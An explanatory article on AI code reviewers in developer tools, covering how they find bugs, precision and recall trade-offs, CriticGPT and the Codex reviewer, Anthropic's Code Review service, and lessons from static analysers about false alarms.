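# AI code reviewers in everyday developer tools: evaluation before release, human oversight and calibrated reliance

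## What an AI code reviewer is and where it sits in developer tools

An AI code reviewer is a language model, usually with tools for searching a code base, that reads a change to a program and reports problems in it. It does part of the work of code review, a long-standing practice in which a programmer other than the author reads a change before it joins the team's shared code.

Most teams review code on the site where they keep it, such as GitHub. A developer works on a separate copy of the code, then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for others to inspect. The site shows the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes (Meta uses "diff" to mean the pull request itself). Colleagues comment on particular lines, the author answers or edits the code, and eventually somebody merges the pull request into the main code. MIT Sloan divides software development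 into six stages: writing lines of code, organising them into files, committing the changes, submitting pull requests, merging, and releasing the product. Review happens between the pull request and the merge, so it can catch mistakes before they reach anyone else's work.

Code review finds defects, spreads knowledge and keeps someone accountable. A second person learns the code and can repair it when its author is away, and a named colleague can answer for having accepted the change. An AI reviewer helps mainly with finding defects. Its comments may teach the author something, but no colleague learns the code from them, and a team can't hold a model accountable after an outage. These limits matter more in some settings than in others. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application, and only the team has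 much knowledge to share or many people to answer to.

### One faulty function, four checks

Suppose an online shop has this function for deciding refunds:

```python
def refund_due(order, days_since_delivery):
    """Full refund up to and including day 30 after delivery."""
    window = 30
    if days_since_delivery < 30:
        return order.total
    return 0
```

According to the description in quotation marks, a customer who returns the goods on day 30 should get a refund. But the code tests for "less than 30", so that customer gets nothing.

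A linter checks source code against fixed rules without running it. Here it would flag `window`, a variable that the function sets but never uses. That warning is correct but unrelated to the fault. The linter would miss the fault because the comparison is valid Python and no general rule forbids it.

A test suite runs the code and compares the results with the expected ones. If the shop's developers wrote tests for day 5 and day 60, both would pass. A test for day 30 would fail immediately and would keep checking that boundary for as long as the team kept it, but somebody has to think of testing day 30 first.

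An AI reviewer can read the description and the code together and report that they don't match, even if nobody has written a rule about refunds. But the model may be wrong, or may comment on the boundary in one run and not in the next. It might also warn that `order` could be empty when all the code that calls the function already rules that out.

A human reviewer may spot the boundary or skim past it. She also brings knowledge from outside the code, for instance that the shop extended its refund period to 60 days last week, so the whole function is out of date. Danjou (2026), in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, writes that AI reviewers handle the question "does this code do what it says?" and leave "should we be doing this at all?" to people. His company sells software that automates merging, but he uses these reviewers himself and says they help. The division is probably less fixed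 than he suggests. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* describes agents that check a pull request against the team's standards and the original plan before a human reviewer sees it. Atlassian is a vendor describing where it thinks the work is heading, but the principle is sound, because a model can check a change against the new refund policy once someone has written the policy where the model can read it.

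The four checks overlap, and it makes sense to run the ones that use the fewest resources first. Anthropic's documentation for its reviewer lists linting and spellchecking among the things a team may want the reviewer to skip if automated checks already cover them.

### Right findings, wrong findings and silence

A finding is one problem that a reviewer reports. The comment about day 30 is a correct finding. The warning about an empty `order` is a false alarm, a finding about a problem that doesn't exist. If the function also paid out the full `order.total` to customers who had already been refunded for one of their items, and the reviewer didn't report it, that would be a missed defect.

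Two ratios summarise how a reviewer does. Precision is the share of its findings that are correct. Recall is the share of the real defects present that it reports. Take an invented trial in which a team runs a reviewer over a batch of pull requests containing 20 real defects, and the reviewer posts 16 findings, each about a different problem:

| | A defect exists | No defect exists |
|---|---|---|
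| Reviewer posts a finding | 12 correct findings | 4 false alarms |
| Reviewer posts nothing | 8 missed defects | no meaningful count |

Precision is 12 out of 16, or 75%. Recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The last cell is empty because it is for pieces of sound code on which the reviewer made no comment, and there is no natural way to count those. People who test reviewers therefore rarely report accuracy, which depends on that number.

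Improving either precision or recall tends to worsen the other. If the team shows developers only the eight findings the model is most confident in, and seven are correct, precision rises to 88% while recall falls to 35%. Developers get fewer comments, most of them correct, but the tool now misses 13 of the 20 defects. Some products offer this choice as a setting, such as the effort level of the review command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. At "low", the command reports only the findings it is most confident in, and from "medium" upward it covers more, at the risk of more false alarms.

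Precision is also much easier to measure than recall. A team can estimate precision by checking the comments it receives, but estimating recall requires knowing how many defects the reviewer missed, which nobody knows in everyday work.

### A review from start to finish

In March 2026 Anthropic released Code Review, a service that comments on GitHub pull requests. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, it is modeled on the system the company runs on nearly all its own pull requests. The service is still a research preview, open to Team and Enterprise customers.

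A team can set up its repository (the store that holds a project's code) so that the review starts when a developer opens a pull request, when they open one and again at every later update, or only when someone asks for it in a comment. Pull requests from forks, separate copies that outsiders often use to contribute, never start a review automatically. Someone with write access to the original repository has to request it.

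Several agents, all instances of the model, then read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel. Each looks for a different class of problem. Anthropic mentions logic errors, security vulnerabilities, broken edge cases and regressions (things that used to work and no longer do). It does not publish how the work is divided among the agents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* reports a complaint from the researcher Nir Zabari that the launch gave no such technical details.

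A verification step then checks each candidate finding from the agents against how the code behaves and discards those that fail. In the refund example, this step should remove the warning about an empty `order`, because the calling code shows that the case can't arise. Verification can raise precision but not recall, because it only checks defects that the agents have already proposed. It lowers recall whenever it discards a correct candidate.

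The system then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines, with a summary on top. The label "important" marks a bug worth fixing before the merge, "nit" marks a minor point, and "pre-existing" marks a bug that was in the code before the change. Anthropic gives an example from TrueNAS, an open-source storage system. While reviewing a change to its encryption code, the tool found a type mismatch in neighbouring code, where a person reading only the changed lines would have had little reason to look. The mismatch was silently wiping the stored encryption keys at every synchronisation.

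By default, the service looks for bugs that would break a program in use and does not report formatting problems or missing tests. In the refund function, it should report the boundary error but would not normally mention the missing test for day 30. Teams can change these defaults with an instruction file called REVIEW.md, where they can redefine what counts as important, limit the number of minor comments, or require every claim about behaviour to cite a line of code.

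An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, and a team that wants one after every update pays each time. Some of the users InfoQ quotes doubted this would be practical for teams that make many changes.

When the agents find nothing, the service records that in the pull request's list of automated checks. The entry's status is always "neutral", whether the review found serious bugs, found none, crashed or ran out of time. Only the entry's title or details distinguish these cases. A developer who checks only the status may therefore not notice that the tool never finished reviewing the pull request.

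### Five places to put a reviewer

Developer tools can run the same underlying model at several points between writing code and merging it into the main codebase. The model's position determines how much information it receives and what its output can affect.

| Place | What the reviewer can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The code that the developer pastes in or attaches | Answer; the developer carries any fix back |
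| Editor | The open file and usually the rest of the project | Mark lines, suggest edits or make them |
| Command line | The developer's local copy, including unfinished work | List findings, apply fixes, post comments on request |
| Pull-request comments | The diff and the repository around it | Comment in front of the whole team |
| Merge gate | The same as a pull-request reviewer | Hold up the merge |

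In a chat window, the model has only the code that someone pastes in. If it is given only the refund function, it can't check whether `order` can be empty, because that depends on code elsewhere, so it can either request that code or guess.

Claude Code's `/code-review` command runs on the command line. It examines the developer's changes since the last version shared with the team, including unfinished work, so it can find a bug before any colleague sees it. With one option, it also applies its own fixes to the developer's files. The command has the same purpose as the pull-request service, but it does not read REVIEW.md. If a team writes its special rules only in that file, the local review can finish without comment and the GitHub review can then report problems in the same code.

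A merge gate is a rule on the hosting site that blocks a merge until certain checks have passed. Anthropic's service does not act as a gate or approve pull requests, and the company leaves approval to people. But each review ends with a machine-readable count of findings at each severity, and a team can write a short script that blocks the merge if the count includes an important finding. A false alarm in a comment takes the author a minute or two to read, while a false alarm at a gate stops the work until someone overrules it. A missed defect goes through in either case. The team also has to decide what the gate should do when the review fails to run properly.

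Most of the competition is among tools that comment on pull requests. InfoQ names GitHub's Copilot code review and CodeRabbit as tools that were already available when Anthropic entered the market, and Danjou adds Greptile and Qodo. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, includes a reviewer. Anthropic also maintains the Claude Code GitHub Action, a lighter and cheaper open-source tool for teams that want to run Claude on their own infrastructure.

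### Why demand grew

Models that criticise code came before these products; OpenAI had already built one, CriticGPT, for research. The amount of code awaiting review has since grown, which Anthropic gives as its reason for building Code Review. Output per engineer at the company had tripled in a year, and its customers reported that reviewers were only skimming many pull requests.

The best evidence that this is a general problem comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton. They studied about 700 firms and 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026, using records from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics to engineering teams. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so they compared the change at each adopter with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted. This method assumes that all the firms would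 otherwise have developed along similar lines. Chen and Stratton defend the assumption by pointing out that how long a firm takes to buy software depends on legal approval, security checks and pilots, which plausibly have little to do with how fast it is growing.

After firms adopted coding agents, which write and submit code with some independence, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Finished work did not rise detectably, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute this to a bottleneck in code review. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back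 for changes nearly doubled.

Those days include time spent waiting as well as reading, so a longer queue could explain much of the delay. A longer queue alone would not explain the extra comments and corrections on each pull request. Either the code needed more work or reviewers had become stricter, and either would take more of reviewers' time.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a single company that had ordered its developers to double their output, found the same shortage. As AI-written pull requests increased, the demand for review exceeded the capacity. Yet developers did not undo or repair merged changes any more often than before, so by those two measures the shortage had not let more bad code through.

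In March 2026, 80% of the firms in the Harvard data used an AI reviewer in some form, but AI wrote only 23% of the review comments, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026).

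## From a research critic to a product: CriticGPT and the Codex reviewer

OpenAI built CriticGPT in 2024 to help the people who grade ChatGPT's answers for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This depends on the graders noticing mistakes, which became harder as ChatGPT improved. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes this growing difficulty as a fundamental limitation of RLHF.

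CriticGPT is a model based on GPT-4 and trained to criticise code. Given a question and an answer, it writes a critique made up of passages quoted from the answer, with a comment on each. In one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. Its code checked whether the file's full path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted that line and correctly pointed out that directories with similar names would pass too, a security hole that would let the function open a file in `/safedir_old`. In the same critique, CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task did not require anything more.

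### Planted bugs

OpenAI paid contractors to plant bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, rather than only collecting opinions on critiques of ordinary answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons. Graders may be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is true. They may also fail to notice that a critique missed a serious problem, because they missed it themselves. And many ordinary answers contain no serious bug.

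A contractor might take a function that returns n separate empty lists, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, and change the expression to `[[]] * n`. This looks equivalent but repeats the same list n times, so an item added to one list appears in all of them. Contractors then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also had instructions to run an existing critic on the altered code and check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this check, but the check made the bugs noticeably subtler.

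Next, the same contractor compared three model-written critiques with her own description. She rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed any severe problem, whether it contained trivial complaints or invented problems, and how good it was overall. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

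Planting bugs gave the contractors something definite to judge. They agreed with one another much more about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unmodified code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 rather than people scored that comparison.

### Thoroughness against invented problems

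The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to catch a given bug, and the more likely it is to contain a false claim. OpenAI controlled this balance with a search procedure that runs each time CriticGPT writes a critique. The procedure forces the model to begin by quoting a passage from the answer, generates four possible continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then forces a further quotation from each of those two and generates four continuations of each. Four rounds produce 28 candidates (4 + 8 + 8 + 8), and the procedure picks the one with the highest total:

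score = reward-model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

With a small modifier, a long critique wins only if the reward model rates it about as highly as a short one. With a larger modifier, long critiques win more often, and they catch more bugs but also invent more problems. The default setting gives about four quoted passages per critique. OpenAI could change this setting without retraining the model, but did not know which setting was best, because finding out would have required a separate round of RLHF data collection for each one, which was too expensive.

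The same trade-off appears in later models. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini on pull requests that had introduced known bugs into open-source projects. It compared a reviewer that read each change once with one that went back over its own comments and searched for anything it had missed. The repeated search produced more comments that were wrong, irrelevant or insignificant, while the single reading missed some of the bugs.

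### What the experiments found

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on code with planted bugs held out from training, and on code with errors that ChatGPT had made naturally and a grader had already spotted. The natural errors were typically less severe and easier to find.

For comparison, contractors from the pool that graded ChatGPT wrote critiques of their own. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per critique, and could run the code. Some worked alone. Others started from a critique that CriticGPT had already filled in, which they could keep, edit, cut or extend. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On naturally occurring errors they preferred the following:

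| Comparison | Preference for the first | 69% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human alone | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Human with CriticGPT against a human alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval is much narrower than the usual 95% one, but all three results would still be clearly above an even split with 95% intervals. The first and last rows are easy to confuse because both figures are 63%. The one in the paper's abstract compares CriticGPT with people, while the one in OpenAI's announcement compares it with ChatGPT.

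On planted bugs, the contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the bugs than people did. CriticGPT trained on similar bugs, so the 63% on natural errors is the better guide to its general ability. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to unfamiliar libraries and hard bugs, and they say that some people could surely outperform the models. A programmer who maintains the code would be harder to outperform than a contractor who had never seen it.

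People working with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone. They reported fewer invented problems than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than people working alone. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and rarely added their own, so they mostly filtered its output, and their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's.

CriticGPT also found problems in training answers, mostly non-code, that an initial rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the rating fell substantially. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6%. Persuasion may explain part of this gap, because the people who saw a critique were shown an objection, and some objections are false.

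The weakest result came from an experiment with programming contest problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the contest's tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Critiques did not significantly help them. The experiment used an early critic without the search procedure, and the wrong solutions were hard to tell from the right ones. But it was the only experiment that checked people's verdicts against a test suite instead of another person's opinion.

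McAleese and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The code was short, with answers containing planted bugs averaging about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). CriticGPT could not handle several files or search a repository. Planted bugs differ from the ones models make, and the team did not study bugs spread across many parts of a program. CriticGPT still often reported problems that did not exist, and according to OpenAI's announcement, graders sometimes made mistakes after reading them. The project's purpose was to improve ChatGPT, but no one measured whether better critiques did so.

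### Why OpenAI did not ship it

OpenAI released the Codex reviewer for developers in September 2025. In December, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. Maja Trębacz knew CriticGPT first-hand because she had devised its search procedure.

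Their main argument is that checking code during training and reviewing it for developers are different jobs. During training, an automatic checker grades a model's code and is meant to catch as many mistakes as possible. It can be over-sensitive because no developer has to read its comments, and it can receive extra information about the task. A shipped reviewer often has only an incomplete description of what the code should do, must work across many languages and local conventions, and loses users if it wastes their time.

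The refund function from the previous section shows the difference. A checker used in training can receive the exact requirement, "full refund up to and including day 30", and mark the test for "less than 30" as wrong. Suppose a developer submits the same function without that description. The comparison may be a mistake, or the shop may offer refunds only for under 30 days. The reviewer may raise a false alarm if it reports a bug, or miss a defect if it reports nothing. Reading the function more carefully doesn't help because the answer depends on the shop's policy, so the most useful comment might be a question about that policy.

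CriticGPT falls between these two jobs. People read its critiques, as they do with a shipped reviewer, but OpenAI paid them to do so, and they could see the full question. A developer waiting to merge a change has less patience. For the Codex reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, on the principle that a comment should be worth more to the developer than the effort of checking it.

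OpenAI also warns against using the same checker to train a code-writing model and to review code in a product. A model trained against a checker learns to produce what the checker rewards, so habits suited to one job can spread to the other. The code-writing model might, for example, become overly cautious or adopt a style that frustrates users. OpenAI therefore trains its reviewer as a separate task.

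### Reading the repository and running the code

Most earlier attempts at automatic review gave the model only the diff, sometimes with a few surrounding lines. This is fast, but the model can't see how the change affects the rest of the program. Trębacz and colleagues compared GPT-5 given only the diff with GPT-5 given access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, using recent changes to popular open-source projects. Experienced software engineers rated each comment for correctness and importance (OpenAI, *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025).

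With only the diff, GPT-5 found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and code execution, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, improving both recall and precision instead of trading one for the other. OpenAI added both abilities together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Each could help in the refund example, where searching the repository would settle the question of the empty `order` and running the function with day 30 would show what it returns.

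Dedicated training improved the reviewer further. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI trained for software work including review, made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments than GPT-5. CodeRabbit, which sells a rival reviewer built on other companies' models, found much the same in its own product. On 25 hard pull requests, GPT-5-Codex passed 64% of the tests and GPT-5 passed 60%, a difference of about one case. But GPT-5-Codex made about 32% fewer comments. The training seems to have improved the model's judgment about what to leave out more than its ability to find bugs.

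These ratings are less reliable than they look. Trębacz, in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even very experienced engineers struggled to judge comments on code they did not maintain. She had the same trouble with her own code. More than once, she dismissed a comment and discovered after an hour's work that Codex was right. If raters make that mistake often, the measured rate of false alarms is too high.

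Tests outside OpenAI give a more mixed picture of context. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AACR-Bench*, ran several models on 200 pull requests and compared their comments with 1,505 that engineers had verified. They tested each model first with the change and its description, and then as an agent that could search the repository:

| Model | Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | No added context | 8.7% | 42.9% |
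| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Agent | 39.9% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | No added context | 7.0% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | Agent | 9.9% | 3.0% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because a correct comment counts as wrong if it isn't on the engineers' list. The fall in recall is harder to explain. Even on problems the engineers had marked as needing context from across the repository, GPT-5.2 found 43% without searching and 3% as an agent, so a lack of information can't be the cause. GPT-5.2 made about a twentieth as many comments as an agent, so the agent's instructions and default behavior probably lowered recall more than access to the repository raised it. Zhang and colleagues ran every agent inside Anthropic's Claude Code, which may also have disadvantaged other companies' models.

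Kumar (2026) found in *SWE-PRBench* that extra context could make models worse at code review. Given the diff and a short summary, eight models detected 15% to 31% of the problems human reviewers had raised. All eight did worse when the prompt also included material from the surrounding code, and worse still when it included information about the tests. But Kumar chose this material in advance and the models could not look anything up, whereas OpenAI's reviewer can investigate a question across files and run the code to answer it.

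### From a grading result to a release

CriticGPT's results were good evidence that it could help graders with short pieces of Python, but they did not justify releasing the same system in a developer tool. In a pull request, the code is longer, its purpose is less clear and the reader has other work to do, so the grading results were poor evidence that CriticGPT would help a developer.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, show how badly such results can transfer. Their critics read the record of a coding agent's work and predict whether it succeeded, rather than writing comments. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks, where success means passing the tests, could not predict what happened to code in real use. Their AUC, the probability that a critic scores a random success above a random failure (0.5 is guessing), was 0.48 for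 whether a pull request would merge and 0.45 for whether the agent's code would survive into the final version. The best critic trained on real use reached 0.69, but it also had far more data, which may account for some of the difference.

One could object that CriticGPT is old and that newer general models make the distinction unimportant, and this is largely right. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues roughly extrapolated that an ordinary model would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to match CriticGPT at finding planted bugs. General progress can close a gap of that size, and by 2025 GPT-5 could find many serious problems from a diff without special training as a reviewer. Spotting bugs in a short Python function no longer requires a dedicated critic.

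But a better model still lacks information that nobody has given it. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model. A separate run of the model compared 339 solutions written by coding agents with reference solutions and listed 882 review comments worth making. Given the repository but no separate description of the task, GPT-5.6 Sol made 23% of these comments. It made 26% when it also had the original request and the full record of the agent's work, including messages, commands and test results, and 30% when it first turned that record into a list of questions to check.

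The gain was larger for the 51 comments that explained why a solution had failed its tests, from 23% to 40%. The model and the code were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the added information and the way the reviewer used it. The reviewer received the request and the work record together, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from knowing the author's intent. GPT-5.6 Sol is also not OpenAI's newest model, and a stronger one may well find more in every condition, though it would still have to guess at a refund policy that nobody had written down.

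Developers can supply some of what is missing. Codex compares the stated purpose of a pull request with the diff, and OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex* tells teams to put their own review rules in a file called AGENTS.md. Codex's performance as a reviewer therefore depends partly on how well a team describes its work, which a test on someone else's code can't measure.

A new model also changes only one part of the product, so the test has to cover the model together with the tools and instructions that developers will get. In Zhang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 had the highest recall of the five models without added context but the lowest when it ran as an agent, missing 97% of the listed problems. Trębacz said static benchmarks would not be enough, so OpenAI piloted the reviewer in her own team, then extended it to the whole company before releasing it to outside users.

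## When a review comment is worth a developer's attention

An AI reviewer can raise far more possible problems than a developer wants to read about, so its makers need a rule for what to post. Trębacz and colleagues want the Codex reviewer to choose findings that score highly on this formula:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the finding is right, and P(incorrect) is one minus that. The cost saved is what the bug would have cost if nobody had commented on it. The cost of checking applies to every finding, right or wrong. A false alarm causes further damage, such as a needless change to working code or a loss of trust in the tool.

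A finding is worth posting if the total is above zero. With p for the probability that it is correct, S for the cost saved, V for the cost of checking and F for the cost of a false alarm, the break-even point follows in three lines:

pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

p(S + F) > V + F

p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose the day-30 bug in the refund function would cause the shop 60 minutes of work, checking the comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 10 minutes of work. The break-even probability is (5 + 10) / (60 + 10), or about 21%. Above that probability, the finding is worth posting, even if it is more likely to be wrong than right. At 50% confidence, the expected gain is 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes.

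A style remark that would save 2 minutes has a break-even probability of 15/12, or 125%, which is impossible. Even if the remark is certainly correct, the developer loses 3 minutes, because checking it takes longer than the time it saves. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in somebody's personal research notebook.

The break-even point moves a long way when the costs change. All the figures in this table are invented:

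| Finding | Saved (min) | Checking (min) | False alarm (min) | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 5 | 10 | 21% |
| Same bug, with a failing run as proof | 60 | 1 | 10 | 16% |
| Same bug, at a merge gate | 60 | 5 | 60 | 54% |
| Security hole | 3,000 | 30 | 10 | 1.3% |
| Style remark | 2 | 5 | 10 | Never pays |

Trębacz and colleagues give no numbers for the terms and call their own balance an "opinionated guess". The time saved is probably the easiest term to overestimate. If the shop's tests would have caught the refund bug ten minutes later, the comment saves about ten minutes rather than 60.

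### Moving the threshold

Suppose a reviewer drafts 100 possible findings about code that contains 60 real defects. It gives each finding a confidence of 90%, 70%, 40%, 25% or 10%, with 20 findings at each level. The confidences are accurate, so 18 of the 20 findings at 90% are correct, and each correct finding concerns a different defect. With the costs of the ordinary bug above, the choice of threshold has these effects:

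| Lowest confidence posted | Comments | Correct | Precision | Recall | Minutes saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 18 | 90% | 30% | 960 |
| 70% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 53% | 1,640 |
| 40% | 60 | 40 | 67% | 67% | 1,900 |
| 25% | 80 | 45 | 56% | 75% | 1,950 |
| 10% | 100 | 47 | 47% | 78% | 1,790 |

Lowering the threshold raises recall and lowers precision. The time saved peaks at a threshold of 25%, because the break-even point of 21% lies between the last two groups. At that threshold, though, 35 of the 80 comments are false alarms. Posting only the findings at 90% would be justified only if a false alarm wasted more than two hours, and nobody spends that long reading a typical wrong comment. On these numbers, the formula alone doesn't justify putting precision first. The case for doing so depends on how false alarms affect the way developers treat all the other comments.

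OpenAI moves its reviewer along this curve with written instructions, which range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Other tools use a numerical confidence score. Real scores are much less accurate than those in the example.

*AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes AutoCommenter, a model-based tool at Google that comments on breaches of the company's coding guidelines. The team began cautiously, posting only comments that scored above 0.98. They then checked several hundred results by hand and found that about 80% of the predictions below the threshold were correct. The model also gave higher scores to predictions about some guidelines than others, whether or not the predictions were correct. Separate thresholds for each programming language did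 not solve this, so the team set one for each guideline.

A second model can check the findings instead, but general-purpose models are poor at rejecting wrong comments that sound plausible. In *CRJudgeBench*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave several models access to Python repositories and asked whether 359 review comments were technically correct. Experts had established that 229 were correct and 130 were wrong. GPT-5.5 caught 9% of the wrong comments, Claude Opus 5 caught 12%, and GLM-5.3, the best of the general-purpose models, caught 21%. A small model that Pan and colleagues trained for the task caught 38%.

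GLM-5.3 rejected only about 1% of the correct comments, so it would do little harm as a filter, but it would raise the share of correct comments only from 64% to 69%. The test may not represent the mistakes of AI reviewers very well, because Pan and colleagues made most of the wrong comments by altering correct human ones, for example by reversing a statement or moving a comment to different code. They also asked for yes-or-no verdicts, and a model that is bad at giving these might still rank findings usefully.

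### What happened with static analysers

Static analysers, including simple ones called linters, search source code for suspicious patterns without running it. For about twenty years, companies have been deciding which of these tools' warnings to show developers.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes three failed early attempts to use FindBugs, an analyser for Java, at the company. In 2006 Google put the results of a nightly run on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 44%, but fixed only 16%, because many of the real bugs were not important enough to fix. Google then posted the warnings as comments in code review, and stopped in 2011, partly because developers had lost confidence in the tool. *Tricorder*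 (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that only 35 developers used FindBugs from the command line in 2014, and 20 of them used it just once that year.

Google's next platform, Tricorder, limited how many "effective false positives" a check could produce. As of 2018, a check that could stop a program from compiling had to produce none, and a check that commented during code review had to stay below 10%. If an analyser's "Not useful" clicks rose too high relative to its "Please fix" clicks, the team switched it off until its makers had improved it. Google later reported an overall effective false-positive rate of just below 5%.

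An effective false positive is a warning on which the developer takes no positive action. Even a correct warning is one if the developer misunderstands it or thinks it trivial, while an incorrect warning is not if it leads the developer to improve the code. One Google check correctly reported that programmers were passing too many arguments to a function, but about once a week somebody filed a complaint that it was wrong. The complaints stopped when the team reworded the message. Google's limit on effective false positives was therefore closer to a limit on comments not worth posting than to a limit on errors.

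The 10% figure is a weak basis for a standard today. Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues admit that its originator chose it somewhat arbitrarily, although it later seemed to suit developers and matched the cutoff at other companies. Developers also gave feedback on only a minority of results. Tricorder was already producing about 93,000 results a day in 2015, but in 2018 developers clicked "Please fix" only about 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" 250 times.

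Poor timing, as well as noise, contributed to the early failures. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes Infer, an analyser whose makers believed they had brought its false-positive rate below 20%. When they ran it overnight and assigned 20 to 30 issues to developers, the developers fixed almost none. When the same analysis commented on changes during code review, they fixed over 70%, with no change in the false-positive rate. A developer in the middle of a review already has the code in mind, so checking a comment takes less effort. AI reviewers that comment on pull requests share this advantage, and developers may tolerate more false alarms from them than from a nightly report.

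### The argument for precision first

OpenAI's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A finding prevents a bug only if a developer reads it and acts on it.
2. False alarms make developers less willing to read the tool's later comments, including the correct ones.
3. The defects missed because developers stop reading outnumber those missed because the threshold is stricter.
4. The tool should therefore reach high precision before its makers try to raise recall.

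An unread comment prevents nothing, at least when the tool can't block a merge. The evidence that false alarms lead developers to ignore comments comes mainly from static analysers. Google found that its developers already tended to ignore these tools, and that any false positive gave them a justification for doing so. An AI reviewer can give better explanations than a static analyser such as FindBugs could, but a fluent explanation of a problem that doesn't exist may take longer to check.

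The premise about missed defects is the uncertain one. In the example with 100 findings, the 25% threshold saves 1,950 minutes if developers read everything, and the 70% threshold saves 1,640. If the extra noise leads developers to skip one comment in six, good and bad alike, the saving at 25% falls to 1,625 minutes, which is less than at 70%. A small loss of attention is enough for the argument to hold, but OpenAI has not published a comparison of how developers respond to a noisier version of its reviewer, so the size of that loss is unknown.

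The argument also applies to some comments more than others. AutoCommenter's users and independent raters disliked some comments that were correct, such as a complaint about a missing full stop. The team switched off 17 guidelines whose comments developers could rarely act on. On past feedback, this change raised the share of comments that developers found useful from 54% to 66%. A tool can drop trivial comments like these without missing any bugs, so its makers should probably remove them before raising the confidence threshold for serious defects.

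### What a quiet reviewer hides

Developers can recognize a false alarm and complain about it, but they can't complain about a finding that the tool withheld, and the missed defect may not come to light for months, if ever. A company that tunes its reviewer on complaints will therefore tend to make it comment less, which can improve its precision while it misses more bugs. Developers may also take a lack of comments to mean that the tool approved their code.

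Augment Code, which sells a rival approach, argues that precision-first thresholds hide real defects. It recommends searching for as many defects as possible, then filtering out false positives before developers see them, so that no finding is discarded before it is investigated. But the filter still needs a threshold, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that even a specially trained filter would let most of the plausible errors through.

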